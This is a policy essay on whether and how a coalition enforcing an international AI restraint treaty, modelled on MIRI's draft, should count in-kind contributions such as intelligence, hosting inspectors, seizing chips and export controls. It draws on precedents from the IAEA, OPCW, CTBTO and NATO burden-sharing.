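# Counting In-Kind Contributions to Enforcing AI Restraint

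## The work of enforcing AI restraint and why money covers only part of it

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to limit or halt the development of dangerous AI systems. The states that join and enforce it form a coalition. Some of the enforcement takes money, such as inspectors' salaries and cameras and sensors for monitored sites. Much of the rest consists of contributions in kind, which are goods, services and actions that states supply instead of money. For example, states search for hidden data centres, admit foreign inspectors, seize smuggled chips in their ports and refuse export licences. Any group of states that shares a burden has to decide whether to count such contributions. The rules that set how much each state owes and what counts towards it make up a burden-sharing scheme. Military alliances, arms control bodies, UN peacekeeping and the European Union have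 some experience with this question, but nobody has experience with it for AI because no general restraint agreement exists as of early December 2026.

An agreement to restrain AI would achieve little without the United States and China, which have so far mostly agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the plan for a dialogue in September ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The two governments also agreed that month on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should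 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives less detail, also mentions "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't describe them. None of the reported agreements limits what either country may train.

National export controls do exist. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on foreign customers who rent American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. The bureau presented the rule as a way to close a gap in the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. The stated reason is the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS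 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These are one country's rules, and they mainly target China, which a restraint agreement would need as a partner.

### Why chips make restraint enforceable

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's output. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A leading model takes so many that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive and use a lot of power, and very few companies can make them. A government that wants to know whether a rival is training a large model can therefore look for the hardware.

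Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on that fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. The November 2025 text has fifteen articles with commentary. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

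The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and requires prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It measures hardware against the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred thousand of them reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. At 700 watts each, they also draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a load that large needs power lines visible in satellite images. The draft therefore doesn't restrict clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bars larger ones outside monitored sites.

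The concentration of the chip supply chain also helps enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines those chips require. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. China has a domestic supply chain, which was still at an early stage when they wrote.

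Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 research on verification lists several ways to do this: keeping logs of chip activity for later audit, re-running a sample of the logged work on trusted machines, and monitoring power draw and network traffic, since large-scale training needs unusually fast links between chips.

All of these measures have gaps. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, may or may not find sites with 1,000, and would have real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year, so enforcers have to find smaller and smaller clusters. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is harder to police than hardware.

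### Four contributions in kind

Under the draft, each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit on its territory, move it into a declared site and register it with the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's secretariat. Inspectors would then continuously monitor how the operators use the chips. Parties would also watch one another and the rest of the world with their own satellites and intelligence services. If there is credible evidence of a violation, the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could order a challenge inspection, and the host state would have 24 hours to open the site. Parties would deny sales of AI chips to non-members by default. They would respond to a violator first with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to sabotage, seizure of hardware and, as a last resort, military strikes.

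Four in-kind contributions provide most of the enforcement work that money does not cover. In the table, a covert training run means that developers train a prohibited model and hide it from the coalition.

| Contribution | Who can supply it | Position in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on covert training runs | Intelligence powers, above all the United States and China | Parties use the means they have; help against non-members is optional (Article X) |
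| Hosting inspectors | States with large data centres | Compulsory (Articles V, VII and X) |
| Seizing smuggled chips | States with transit ports and trading hubs | "Reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales (Article V); seizure of clusters is a permitted action against violators (Article XII) |
| Running export controls | Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Compulsory for every party (Article VI) |

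Two entries may not fit a count of members' contributions. An obligation to admit inspectors may not count as a contribution at all. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips come from, might never sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of the largest contributions would then come from outside the coalition, and a scheme that counts only members' efforts would leave it out.

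A bigger budget would not replace any of the four. The Technical Body could hire analysts, but Scher and colleagues decided against giving it its own intelligence service. They say a mandate for one at the required level would be unprecedented, and they rely instead on what national services choose to share. Containers in a foreign port can be inspected only if the local authorities open them. ASML needs licences from the Dutch government to export its machines, and a state that uses its control over such a chokepoint gives up sales, which no treaty budget counts. Money can help with some tasks. Under the draft's appendix on finding chips, governments would buy hardware from private owners, or subsidise their electricity, to bring the hardware into monitored sites. But the states most able to pay are not necessarily those most able to help. Smuggling routes might single out Malaysia, for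 example, which a formula based on wealth would not do.

### Free-riding and the capacity key

If a coalition prevents dangerous AI, every state benefits, including those that did nothing. Free-riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser gave the standard account of free-riding among allies in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), arguing that large members end up carrying a disproportionate share of the burden.

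A toy example shows how the state with the larger stake can end up supplying all the enforcement. Suppose a state gains *v* · ln(*G*) from a total enforcement effort *G*, and each unit of effort costs its supplier 1. A state acting for itself adds effort until the next unit brings it a gain of exactly 1, which happens when *G* equals *v*. Give a large state a stake of *v* = 10 and a small one *v* = 2. The large state supplies 10 units. The small state would supply 2 if it were alone, but with 10 already supplied, it adds none. The large state therefore has five-sixths of the total stake but supplies all the effort. The total is also too small, because the two states' combined gain, net of cost, would be greatest at 12 units. Olson and Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO's figures for 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger fraction of their income on defence.

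Extending this to AI is an inference, and it works better for some contributions than for others. The model treats every unit of effort as interchangeable. Its prediction looks sound for intelligence, because American satellites can stand in for Belgian ones. But if the Netherlands sells lithography machines to a violator, no other country can make up for it. Here a small state controls something the large ones cannot supply, and if it does not act, the whole effort could fail.

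The draft makes free-riding easy. Under Article I each party "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by the others to stop AI development in non-member states, so a party can meet that duty by not interfering. Under Article X parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous work in those states. Scher and colleagues defend leaving out a duty to spy by arguing that superintelligence threatens everyone, which gives all parties a strong reason to keep watch anyway. This argument is convincing for the United States and China, but for a small ally it is close to the reasoning that Olson and Zeckhauser showed to fail. The small ally cares about the threat, but it also knows that Washington and Beijing are already watching.

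In a later post, MIRI argues that countries outside the agreement need costly monitoring even when they turn out to be harmless, and that the expense may deter new members, especially early on, when there are many outsiders and few parties. Small countries are the most likely to hesitate, because the costs are large relative to their economies and they have less of an intelligence apparatus to build on. This is compatible with Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation of why a small ally chooses to do little, since a small state has even more reason to hold back if doing its part would hurt it more. MIRI proposes that wealthier parties share costs with lower-income countries and give them technical assistance. It also proposes that the founding members, which it expects to include the United States and China, do much of the groundwork while monitoring is most expensive, so the large states would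 in effect accept their disproportionate share in advance.

The usual tool for dividing a burden is a capacity key, a formula that sets each state's share, mostly from income and population. The European Union's 2024 asylum rules contain one that gives the two factors equal weight. If an imaginary AI coalition with a budget of $1 billion used the same formula, a state with 20 percent of the members' combined income and 10 percent of their population would have a share of 15 percent and owe $150 million. If the coalition valued that state's intelligence reports at $40 million, it would credit that amount against what the state owes, and the state would pay $110 million. The hard part of this calculation is deciding what the reports are worth.

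### What the draft says about money

The MIRI draft covers finance in one sentence. Under Article III, paragraph 5, the members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the Council decides. The draft does not tie that scale to members' capacity to pay. The other parties owe no dues, so a credit would have nothing to reduce. The Netherlands could run the most valuable export controls in the coalition, or Singapore could seize a shipload of chips, and neither would have dues to offset.

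None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles credits in-kind contributions from the Council's own members. The United States and China could agree on such credits when they set the scale, but the draft gives them no list of what counts and no method for valuing it. The regular budget also leaves out most of what enforcement costs. Each party finds and consolidates its own chips, sets up its own agency to police research and uses its own intelligence services, and it pays for all of this itself. MIRI proposes in the later post that wealthier parties help poorer ones, but the treaty text has no such provision.

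Omitting a formula is defensible in a first draft. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes, and a treaty that begins with two paying members can operate without a formula. The omission begins to matter when a third state joins the Council, or when an ordinary party asks why it should police its ports for nothing.

### What a count is for

A coalition might count in-kind contributions in order to reduce dues, hand out benefits, or answer accusations of free-riding, and how accurate the count must be depends on the purpose.

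Reducing a member's dues to reflect its in-kind contributions requires putting a monetary value on them. If the $1 billion above is a cash budget, the other members have to cover the $40 million credited to one state, or inspectors go unpaid. This sets members against one another, because each has a reason to dispute the value assigned to the others' contributions.

Benefits can depend on a coarser measure, such as a minimum level of effort. In the MIRI draft they depend on membership alone, because only parties may operate large AI clusters, and only under supervision. MIRI's later post adds access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, partly to weaken the incentive to free-ride. A coalition could also give more computing time to states that contribute more. But MIRI offers this access to attract hesitant countries, and the states least able to contribute would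 get the least of it.

An accusation of free-riding requires a record of work that other governments believe, but not a price for that work or a minimum level of effort. Article XI has a procedure for complaints about how a party implements the treaty, but no article says how much a party must do to watch outsiders or search cargo, so a party that follows the rules at home and leaves that work to others has complied. A tally of work done would at least show which parties were doing it. This would suit a port state, which can photograph the chips it has seized, but an intelligence service that located a covert training run might be unable to reveal that it had done anything.

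## Whether hosting inspectors is a contribution or a duty

A coalition has to decide what counts as a contribution before it can value one. No treaty contains a general definition, but the way existing treaties divide costs suggests three tests. A contribution should serve the common aim, which here is to prevent prohibited training. It should require the state to give something up. And it should go beyond both what the state already owes and what it would have done anyway.

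A state that lends the coalition ten chip engineers and keeps paying their salaries clearly makes a contribution. Sharing a satellite image that a government already has costs it almost nothing, yet the image may help more than the ten engineers, so the cost test, which measures sacrifice, can miss usefulness. Tracking down an illegal chip cluster on a state's own soil is useful and expensive, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires it, so the work doesn't go beyond the state's obligations.

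Hosting inspectors serves the common aim and costs the host something. The dispute is over whether it is extra.

### What a host gives up

The Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates the practical work of hosting inspectors. A member must issue visas valid for at least two years to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and name points of entry from which a team can reach any site within 12 hours. It must also arrange interpreters, transport, working space, lodging, meals and medical care. It may send escorts, and most governments would want to.

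These chores are cheap compared with the hardware. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty inspectors would cost $3.9 million a year at $130,000 each, or $90 million at $3 million each. A site with 100,000 H100s holds more than $3 billion in chips at 2025 prices. In most systems the inspectorate pays the salaries, so the host's share is smaller still.

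Interruptions to operators' work could be a greater burden. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. The coalition's technical body could limit the speed of the chips or of the links between them, to make permitted work easier to distinguish from prohibited training. If it could not get enough assurance, operators would have to switch off the chips. For medium-sized training runs, operators would also have to disclose all their training code and data, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

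That last requirement shows why exposing secrets is the most serious burden of hosting inspectors. The code may be the most valuable thing a company owns, and the data may include medical or banking records. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. They treat this tradeoff as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements, because they expect armies and intelligence agencies to run secret work on the same kinds of chips.

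### The case against giving credit, and two replies

The argument against credit is that inspections are needed only because the inspected state has large clusters. Admitting inspectors makes its activity tolerable to everyone else, as hygiene inspections do for a restaurant, and no city gives restaurants a tax rebate for being inspected. Scher and colleagues point to similar arrangements in American industry. Slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspection staff on site, and each commercial nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors. They present the supervised use of AI chips under their draft as a reason to join.

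A host government that reveals secrets to inspectors suffers a real loss, whoever caused the inspection. But duties can involve losses too, so the loss alone doesn't make hosting a contribution. The loss would also be hard to credit honestly, because a government could claim more credit by declaring more of its sites sensitive, and nobody could check a secret's value without learning it.

Treaties generally protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see, not through payments. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state facing a challenge inspection shield sensitive installations and propose other ways of proving its compliance. The AI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though Scher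 and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair. Harack and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could test claims without revealing the underlying data. If that works, hosting inspectors would put fewer secrets at risk, which would weaken any case for crediting the host.

The other reply is that credit can persuade a reluctant state to accept inspectors. Between two rivals this is rarely necessary, because each gets to inspect the other in return. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties relied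 on the parties inspecting each other 95 percent of the time.

The reply is much stronger for third countries. In the AI draft, the inspectors who approve a medium-sized training run represent the United States and China, wherever the run takes place. A French company would have to show its code to both, but France would get no matching right to approve runs in Texas or Shenzhen. Credit, or a neutral inspectorate, might well decide whether a third country joins. Multilateral treaties in the same dataset used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for bilateral ones. But an inducement to join needn't grow with every day an inspector spends in the country.

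### One hundred clusters and one cluster

An example shows the problem when it does grow. Suppose two states have equal shares under the capacity key and the coalition needs $40 million in cash. One state has 100 monitored clusters and the other has one. Each cluster takes 50 inspector-days a year at $2,000 a day, so inspections cost $10 million in the first state and $100,000 in the second. The $40 million includes both sums.

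If the coalition credits each host with $2,000 per inspector-day, the credits total $10.1 million. The coalition still needs its $40 million, so it has to assess each state at $25.05 million before subtracting the credits. The table compares the result with two other rules.

| Rule | State with 100 clusters pays | State with one cluster pays |
|---|---|---|
| Members share all costs equally | $20.00 million | $20.00 million |
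| Hosts get credit per inspector-day | $15.05 million | $24.95 million |
| Each state pays for its own inspections | $24.95 million | $15.05 million |

The credit moves almost $5 million onto the state with one cluster, although the larger state's chips cause 99 percent of the inspection work and the larger state gets to use them. The credit also rewards inefficiency. If the larger state split every cluster between two buildings and each building needed 50 inspector-days, its credit would double. The credit would therefore pay parties to scatter their chips, although the AI draft forbids them from using so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible.

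Charging each state for its own inspections rightly encourages it to consolidate its clusters. But because every declared cluster adds to the bill, it also gives a government a reason to leave small, hard-to-find ones off the register. Simply sharing the cost therefore looks better than it does at first.

The question is harder when the facility is foreign-owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention distinguishes an inspected state from a host state, which has another member's facility on its territory. The host has to help the inspectors, but most of the obligations fall on the inspected state. Applying this distinction to data centres is an inference and appears nowhere in the draft. If an AI treaty did apply it, and an American company ran a large data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia would have a decent claim to credit for hosting inspectors, since the inspected chips would count as another state's.

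### Who pays under existing treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest inspection system that resembles what an AI treaty would need. The agency reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Under the model agreement for states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the state and the agency each bear their own expenses. The agency repays the state for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific agency request, if it agreed to do so beforehand. It also pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request. A state that is not a member of the agency has to repay all the agency's safeguards expenses.

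Under an existing rule, a member gets nothing for hosting ordinary inspections and is paid only for meeting unusual requests. This fits the view that hosting them is ordinarily a duty.

The United States is an exception, because the treaty doesn't require states with nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. It opened civilian facilities to the IAEA anyway, partly to show its allies that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. That was a contribution by all three tests: it served the treaty, it cost something, and no rule required it. Yet it earned no special financial treatment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation, *§ 75.46 Expenses*, provides for repaying operators only for extraordinary expenses agreed in advance and for extra measurements or samples. Other members get the same terms for inspections they are required to accept.

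The Chemical Weapons Convention divides costs differently for weapons and industry. Under OPCW's *Article IV*, a state that possesses chemical weapons pays for their destruction and for the inspectors who check their storage and destruction, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. This rule, the third in the table above, rests on the idea that the possessor caused the problem. All members fund inspections of ordinary chemical plants through dues on a scale based on the United Nations one. The organisation also repays hosts for the inspectors' lodging, meals, transport and interpreters. For a challenge inspection, the Council may consider making the accuser pay if the accusation was abusive.

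One provision works a little like a credit. If two possessor states already inspect each other under their own agreement, and the Council is satisfied with it, the OPCW carries out only complementary checks. All members share the cost of those checks, so states that accept each other's inspectors can reduce what they owe the organisation. They get the reduction because their arrangement saves the OPCW work, which is a better reason for one than the number of days inspectors spend in the country. The United States and China could claim something similar if they inspected each other's data centres.

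Shared dues now cover almost all of the OPCW's costs. For 2026 the OPCW (2025) budgeted about €80.0 million in dues and only €247,835 in repayments from possessor states, or about 0.3 percent as much. It approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Repayments are small because inspectors have little destruction left to watch, since the last declared stockpile, in the United States, was gone by July 2023. Members haven't given up on making possessors pay. Some possessors are behind on their repayments, and 32 members are behind on their dues.

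AI chips seem more like chemical plants than chemical weapons, because they have legitimate uses. That favours sharing the cost of monitoring clusters, with the owner's state paying only where it broke the rules. This is again an inference from another field, and it would need some adjustment because chemical plants exist in many countries, while the largest AI clusters are in very few.

### Monitoring stations in the United States

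Hosting is different in the network that detects nuclear explosions, because the host provides a place from which to watch others, and its own conduct did not create the need, or at least not alone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) plans 337 facilities, 39 of them hosted by the United States. CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* (2026) describes the installation of the last American one, which detects very low-frequency sound. Engineers reached the site in a 24-metre sailing boat, slept aboard for 20 days and carried the equipment over the rocks by hand, including more than 700 kilograms of batteries, work that nobody could call a by-product of normal government.

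According to CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* and *Voluntary Contribution by the United States*, the country also pays voluntarily to keep all the facilities on its territory running. But hosts in the test-ban network are responsible for operating and maintaining auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request, as CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) explains. CBRNE Central reports that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs 24 of the American stations, including auxiliary seismic ones. Only American spending on the other kinds of station exceeds what a host normally owes.

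The United States' obligations are unclear because it has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and the treaty has not entered into force. But the CTBTO also concludes agreements with host states, which its *Facility Agreements* describes as a formal commitment to host a facility and to cooperate. Hosting becomes an obligation once a state signs one, so whether it counts as extra depends on whether the count starts before or after the signature.

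The strongest call for credit comes from DiNanno, a critic of the CTBTO, who complains in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that American taxpayers pay twice, because Washington gives the organisation about $29 million a year and also funds its own stations. He would have the United States cover roughly 22 percent of the stations' upkeep, in line with its share of the UN budget, and the CTBTO cover the rest. This is reasonable as accounting, since if the common budget pays to maintain other hosts' stations, an American station that does the same work deserves the same treatment. The CTBTO already has a procedure for reducing the dues of states that meet certain station costs themselves.

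DiNanno also gives a good reason not to credit hosting alone. He describes how Russia shut down a monitoring station in 2019 after a failed test of a nuclear-powered missile, and cites a State Department report that China frequently blocked data from its stations. A station that stops sending data when something happens fails the common-aim test, however much its host spends on it, so any credit would have to depend on the data arriving.

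Some hosting passes every test for a contribution with little dispute. The CTBTO planned an exercise in Namibia for 2026 in which experts would simulate an inspection of a suspected nuclear test. Namibia was not under suspicion and had no duty to offer its territory. An AI coalition might need similar help, such as a country volunteering to host the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

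### When a contribution also benefits its supplier

DiNanno's complaint leaves out what the United States gets from its stations, though he allows that the monitoring may have some value to the American military. Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances also leaves out such private benefits, because it treats security for all the allies as the only product. In *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975), Todd Sandler and Jon Cauley instead treated defence as a joint product, in which one activity yields several benefits, some shared and some private. A frigate, for example, helps to deter the common enemy and also patrols its owner's fishing grounds. The larger the private part, the less an ally gains by leaving the work to others. Sandler and John Forbes later argued that this helped to explain why NATO's burdens came to match members' benefits more closely after the late 1960s, when the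 alliance relied more on conventional forces.

In the toy example of the two states with stakes of 10 and 2, the large state supplied all 10 units of effort. Suppose the small state now also gets a private gain of 4 · ln(1 + *g*) from its own effort *g*. The large state still wants the total to reach 10. At that total, one more unit brings the small state 2/10 from the common benefit and 4/(1 + *g*) from the private one. It stops adding effort when the two sum to 1, which happens at *g* = 4. The small state supplies 4 units and the large state cuts back to 6, so the private benefit makes the division fairer but doesn't increase total enforcement.

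The case for giving the small state credit for its 4 units is that they serve the common aim and cost the state something. But the state supplied them without being offered any credit, so they fail the part of the extra-effort test that concerns what a state would have done anyway.

This suggests subtracting private benefits, so that only the net cost counts. Indonesia's auxiliary seismic stations, for example, support the test-ban network and also supply data to the country's tsunami warning system. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one station costs $1 million a year to run and that Indonesia would otherwise spend $600,000 on a separate instrument for tsunamis. The station's net cost is then $400,000. In 2025 Italy and the European Union paid for work that restored data from two Indonesian stations, so Indonesia was presumably not benefiting enough from them to keep them running by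 itself. Subtracting the full value of tsunami warnings would have suggested the opposite.

The price of the cheapest substitute sets an upper limit on what a state saves, but often no substitute is on sale. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say what it would pay for the data from its own stations if the treaty did not exist, and an official who knew the figure would have an incentive to understate it. Subtracting these savings from a state's credit would also discourage a sensible remedy for free-riding. The CTBTO advertises the civil uses of its data because they give countries a reason to look after their stations. A country that lost credit for each civil use would have an incentive to keep quiet about such uses or not develop them.

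One clear private benefit of hosting inspectors is permission to run large AI clusters. For a state with a commercial data centre, that permission is probably worth far more than the cost of escorts and interrupted work. This is reason enough to give no credit for routine hosting, and a coalition wouldn't have to estimate the permission's exact value. Secret military sites might be an exception, because the loss of secrecy could outweigh the use of the chips.

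For most other contributions, no one can observe what a state would have done anyway. Buyers of carbon offsets face the same difficulty when a landowner promises not to cut down a forest that might have been safe in any case. What the treaty requires is a better baseline than past behaviour. If a coalition credited only increases after some starting year, a state that had run monitoring stations for decades would earn nothing for them, while a latecomer would earn credit for its first. A treaty baseline will sometimes reward states for things they would have done anyway, but other governments can check it by reading the text. It also makes the credit a state can earn depend on how precisely the drafters write its duties.

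## Measuring spending, activity or results: the NATO debate

Even a treaty that spells out every duty leaves open how to measure what states do beyond those duties. If a customs service searches cargo for AI chips, the coalition could count the officers and money behind the searches (an input measure), the containers they open (an activity measure), or the banned chips they find and identify (an output measure). The outcome the coalition wants is that no prohibited training takes place. Inputs are usually the easiest of these to check but the furthest from that outcome.

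NATO's members have argued for most of the alliance's history about whether to measure spending, activity or results, and nearly everything they contribute is in kind. The common funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The United States alone spent more than $800 billion on defence that year. But NATO has no system of credits. A member's share of the common funds depends on national income, and high defence spending doesn't reduce it. The debate is therefore relevant to measuring contributions, but much less so to pricing them.

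### The 2 percent guideline and the less public measures

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend 2 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. Heads of government adopted the guideline at their 2014 summit in Wales and gave themselves a decade to move towards it. They added that at least 20 percent of defence spending should go on major equipment, including related research, so a member could not meet both guidelines just by spending more on salaries. In 2025 they replaced the 2 percent guideline with 3.5 percent by 2035, plus up to 1.5 percent for a looser category of security-related spending.

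NATO members' defence spending has risen a great deal since the 2014 Wales summit. CSIS counts three members at 2 percent of GDP in 2014 and seven in 2022. The average share that members spend on equipment rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025. For 2026, *Defence Spending* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, lists only Slovenia below 2 percent and only Norway below the equipment guideline.

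Both guidelines measure inputs, and they cover only part of what NATO tracks. Officials speak of a triad of cash, capabilities and contributions. Cash means defence spending, and capabilities are the forces and equipment that a member could make available to the alliance. Contributions, as ICDS (2024) explains, have historically meant the forces that members send on NATO missions. Writers on NATO usually call both capabilities and contributions "outputs", but sending troops is closer to an activity, since a headcount doesn't measure what the troops achieved.

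In an Atlantic Council brief, *We don't really know which NATO allies are pulling their weight*, Deni (2023) reports that NATO uses eleven measures of burden-sharing, two of inputs and nine of outputs. NATO keeps most of the output data secret. One output is the share of a member's forces that is deployable, meaning able to operate abroad. Another is the share that is sustainable, meaning the member can keep it abroad while other units rest and train to replace it. An army of 10,000 might be able to send 4,000 soldiers abroad once but keep only 800 there year after year.

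NATO also measures whether members build the forces it asks for. *Clearing the Air on Transatlantic Burden-Sharing, Part 2* (Becker 2017) describes the four-year planning cycle. Members first agree on the kinds of operations the alliance should be able to conduct. Military staff then work out the minimum forces required, and the alliance divides these into targets for each member. A member that wants to refuse a target needs the backing of at least one other member. Later reviews check each member's progress. Becker, then an adviser at the US mission to NATO, adds that a country spending less than 2 percent finds it hard to win such backing, so the input guideline helps enforce the output targets.

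NATO could have given its output measures a bigger public role. In 2011 its lessons-learned centre in Lisbon, JALLC, looked for a simple set for defence ministers. *Motivating Improved Contributions to the Alliance* (JALLC, 2011) describes how the team cut hundreds of candidates to 25, asked members for comments and ended with thirteen. The team wanted measures that were simple, made sense and needed no new data or definitions. It collected more than 700 data items to show that it could calculate all thirteen. Three years later the heads of government endorsed two input measures. *Redefining NATO Security Investment* (Daniels and Hicks, 2018) suggests that 2 percent appealed because it was simple to verify and signalled political will.

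### What NATO counts as defence spending

An input measure has to define the input, and the definition determines which kinds of help are recognized. NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as payments by a national government specifically for the needs of its own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance as a whole. Payments by regional and local authorities don't count.

Pensions for retired soldiers and civilian defence staff count the same as spending on ammunition. Research counts even if the project fails. Civil defence, such as shelters for the public, doesn't count. Police and coast guards count only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command. For projects that serve both civilian and military purposes, a member may include the military part if it can separately account for or estimate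 the cost of that part.

Military aid follows stricter rules. When one ally gives aid to another, only the donor counts it, which prevents double counting. Aid to a partner country outside the alliance counts only if it goes through a NATO-managed trust fund on a list that all members have approved. Weapons that a member sends directly to a partner don't count, although they may do more for the alliance's security than another year of pension payments.

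NATO has no rules for AI enforcement, but rules like those it uses to count defence spending would favour some contributors over others. The pensions of retired intelligence officers would count in full. Money that a city-owned port authority spent on searching containers for chips would not count. If a national customs service bought a scanner to look for both chips and drugs, it could claim only the share of the cost for chips. A grant to help a non-member police its ports would count only if it passed through an approved fund. The sales that a Dutch company gave up under export controls would not count, because no government made a payment.

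Some analysts would widen NATO's definition of defense spending. CSIS's *Pulling Their Weight* adds spending on police, courts and fire services, aid to Ukraine and the cost of giving up Russian energy. By that count, at least 13 members contributed more than 4 percent of GDP. Giving up Russian energy cost Lithuania about 3.2 percent of its GDP.

That last figure is probably far too high. CSIS calculated it from the fall in the value of energy imports from Russia between 2021 and 2022, after adjusting for prices. A country that stops buying $100 million of Russian oil and buys Norwegian oil for $110 million has lost $10 million, plus whatever it spent on new terminals, but the CSIS method records $100 million. An AI coalition would make the same mistake if it credited export controls with the full value of the sales they prevented, since the seller may find other customers and saves the cost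 of making any goods it doesn't sell.

### The case for output measures

Critics of the 2 percent guideline object to its denominator, GDP, as well as its numerator, defence spending. A country with an economy of €100 billion and a defence budget of €1.9 billion misses the guideline. If a recession shrinks the economy to €94 billion, the share rises to 2.02 percent and the country passes without spending any more on defence. Schuette (2021), in *Toward a meaningful metric*, a brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, gives Greece as a real case. Daniels and Hicks note that the opposite happened to Poland and Romania, which expected to reach 2 percent in 2017 but fell short because their economies grew faster than forecast.

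Money can also go on things that do little for the alliance. Most Greek defence spending went on salaries and pensions when Daniels and Hicks wrote. American spending also supports commitments in Asia and the Middle East. Europeans waste money through duplication. Schuette counts 17 types of tank among EU members against one in the United States, and 20 types of fighter aircraft against six. Each extra type needs its own spare parts and training, so the same budget yields fewer usable forces.

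Schuette would replace the 2 percent target with a measure that combines the capabilities members provide and the troops they deploy. A broader version would add non-military work such as development aid, but only if members first agreed on common objectives for it. Schuette worries that this version could blur NATO's purpose.

Critics like to compare Denmark, which spent well under 2 percent for years, with Greece, which spent well over it. CSIS's *Counting Dollars or Measuring Value* divides the number of troops each country sent to Afghanistan by the size of its active forces. By that measure, Denmark ranked in the top seven in all four phases of the war, while Greece was in the bottom quarter in three. According to Deni, Danish soldiers fought in the south, where the fighting was among the heaviest, and had one of the highest casualty rates per head of population. Greek soldiers mostly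 served at Kabul airport and in medical facilities. But critics picked two countries that suit their argument. Estonia, by contrast, met the 2 percent guideline and was in the top quarter in two phases.

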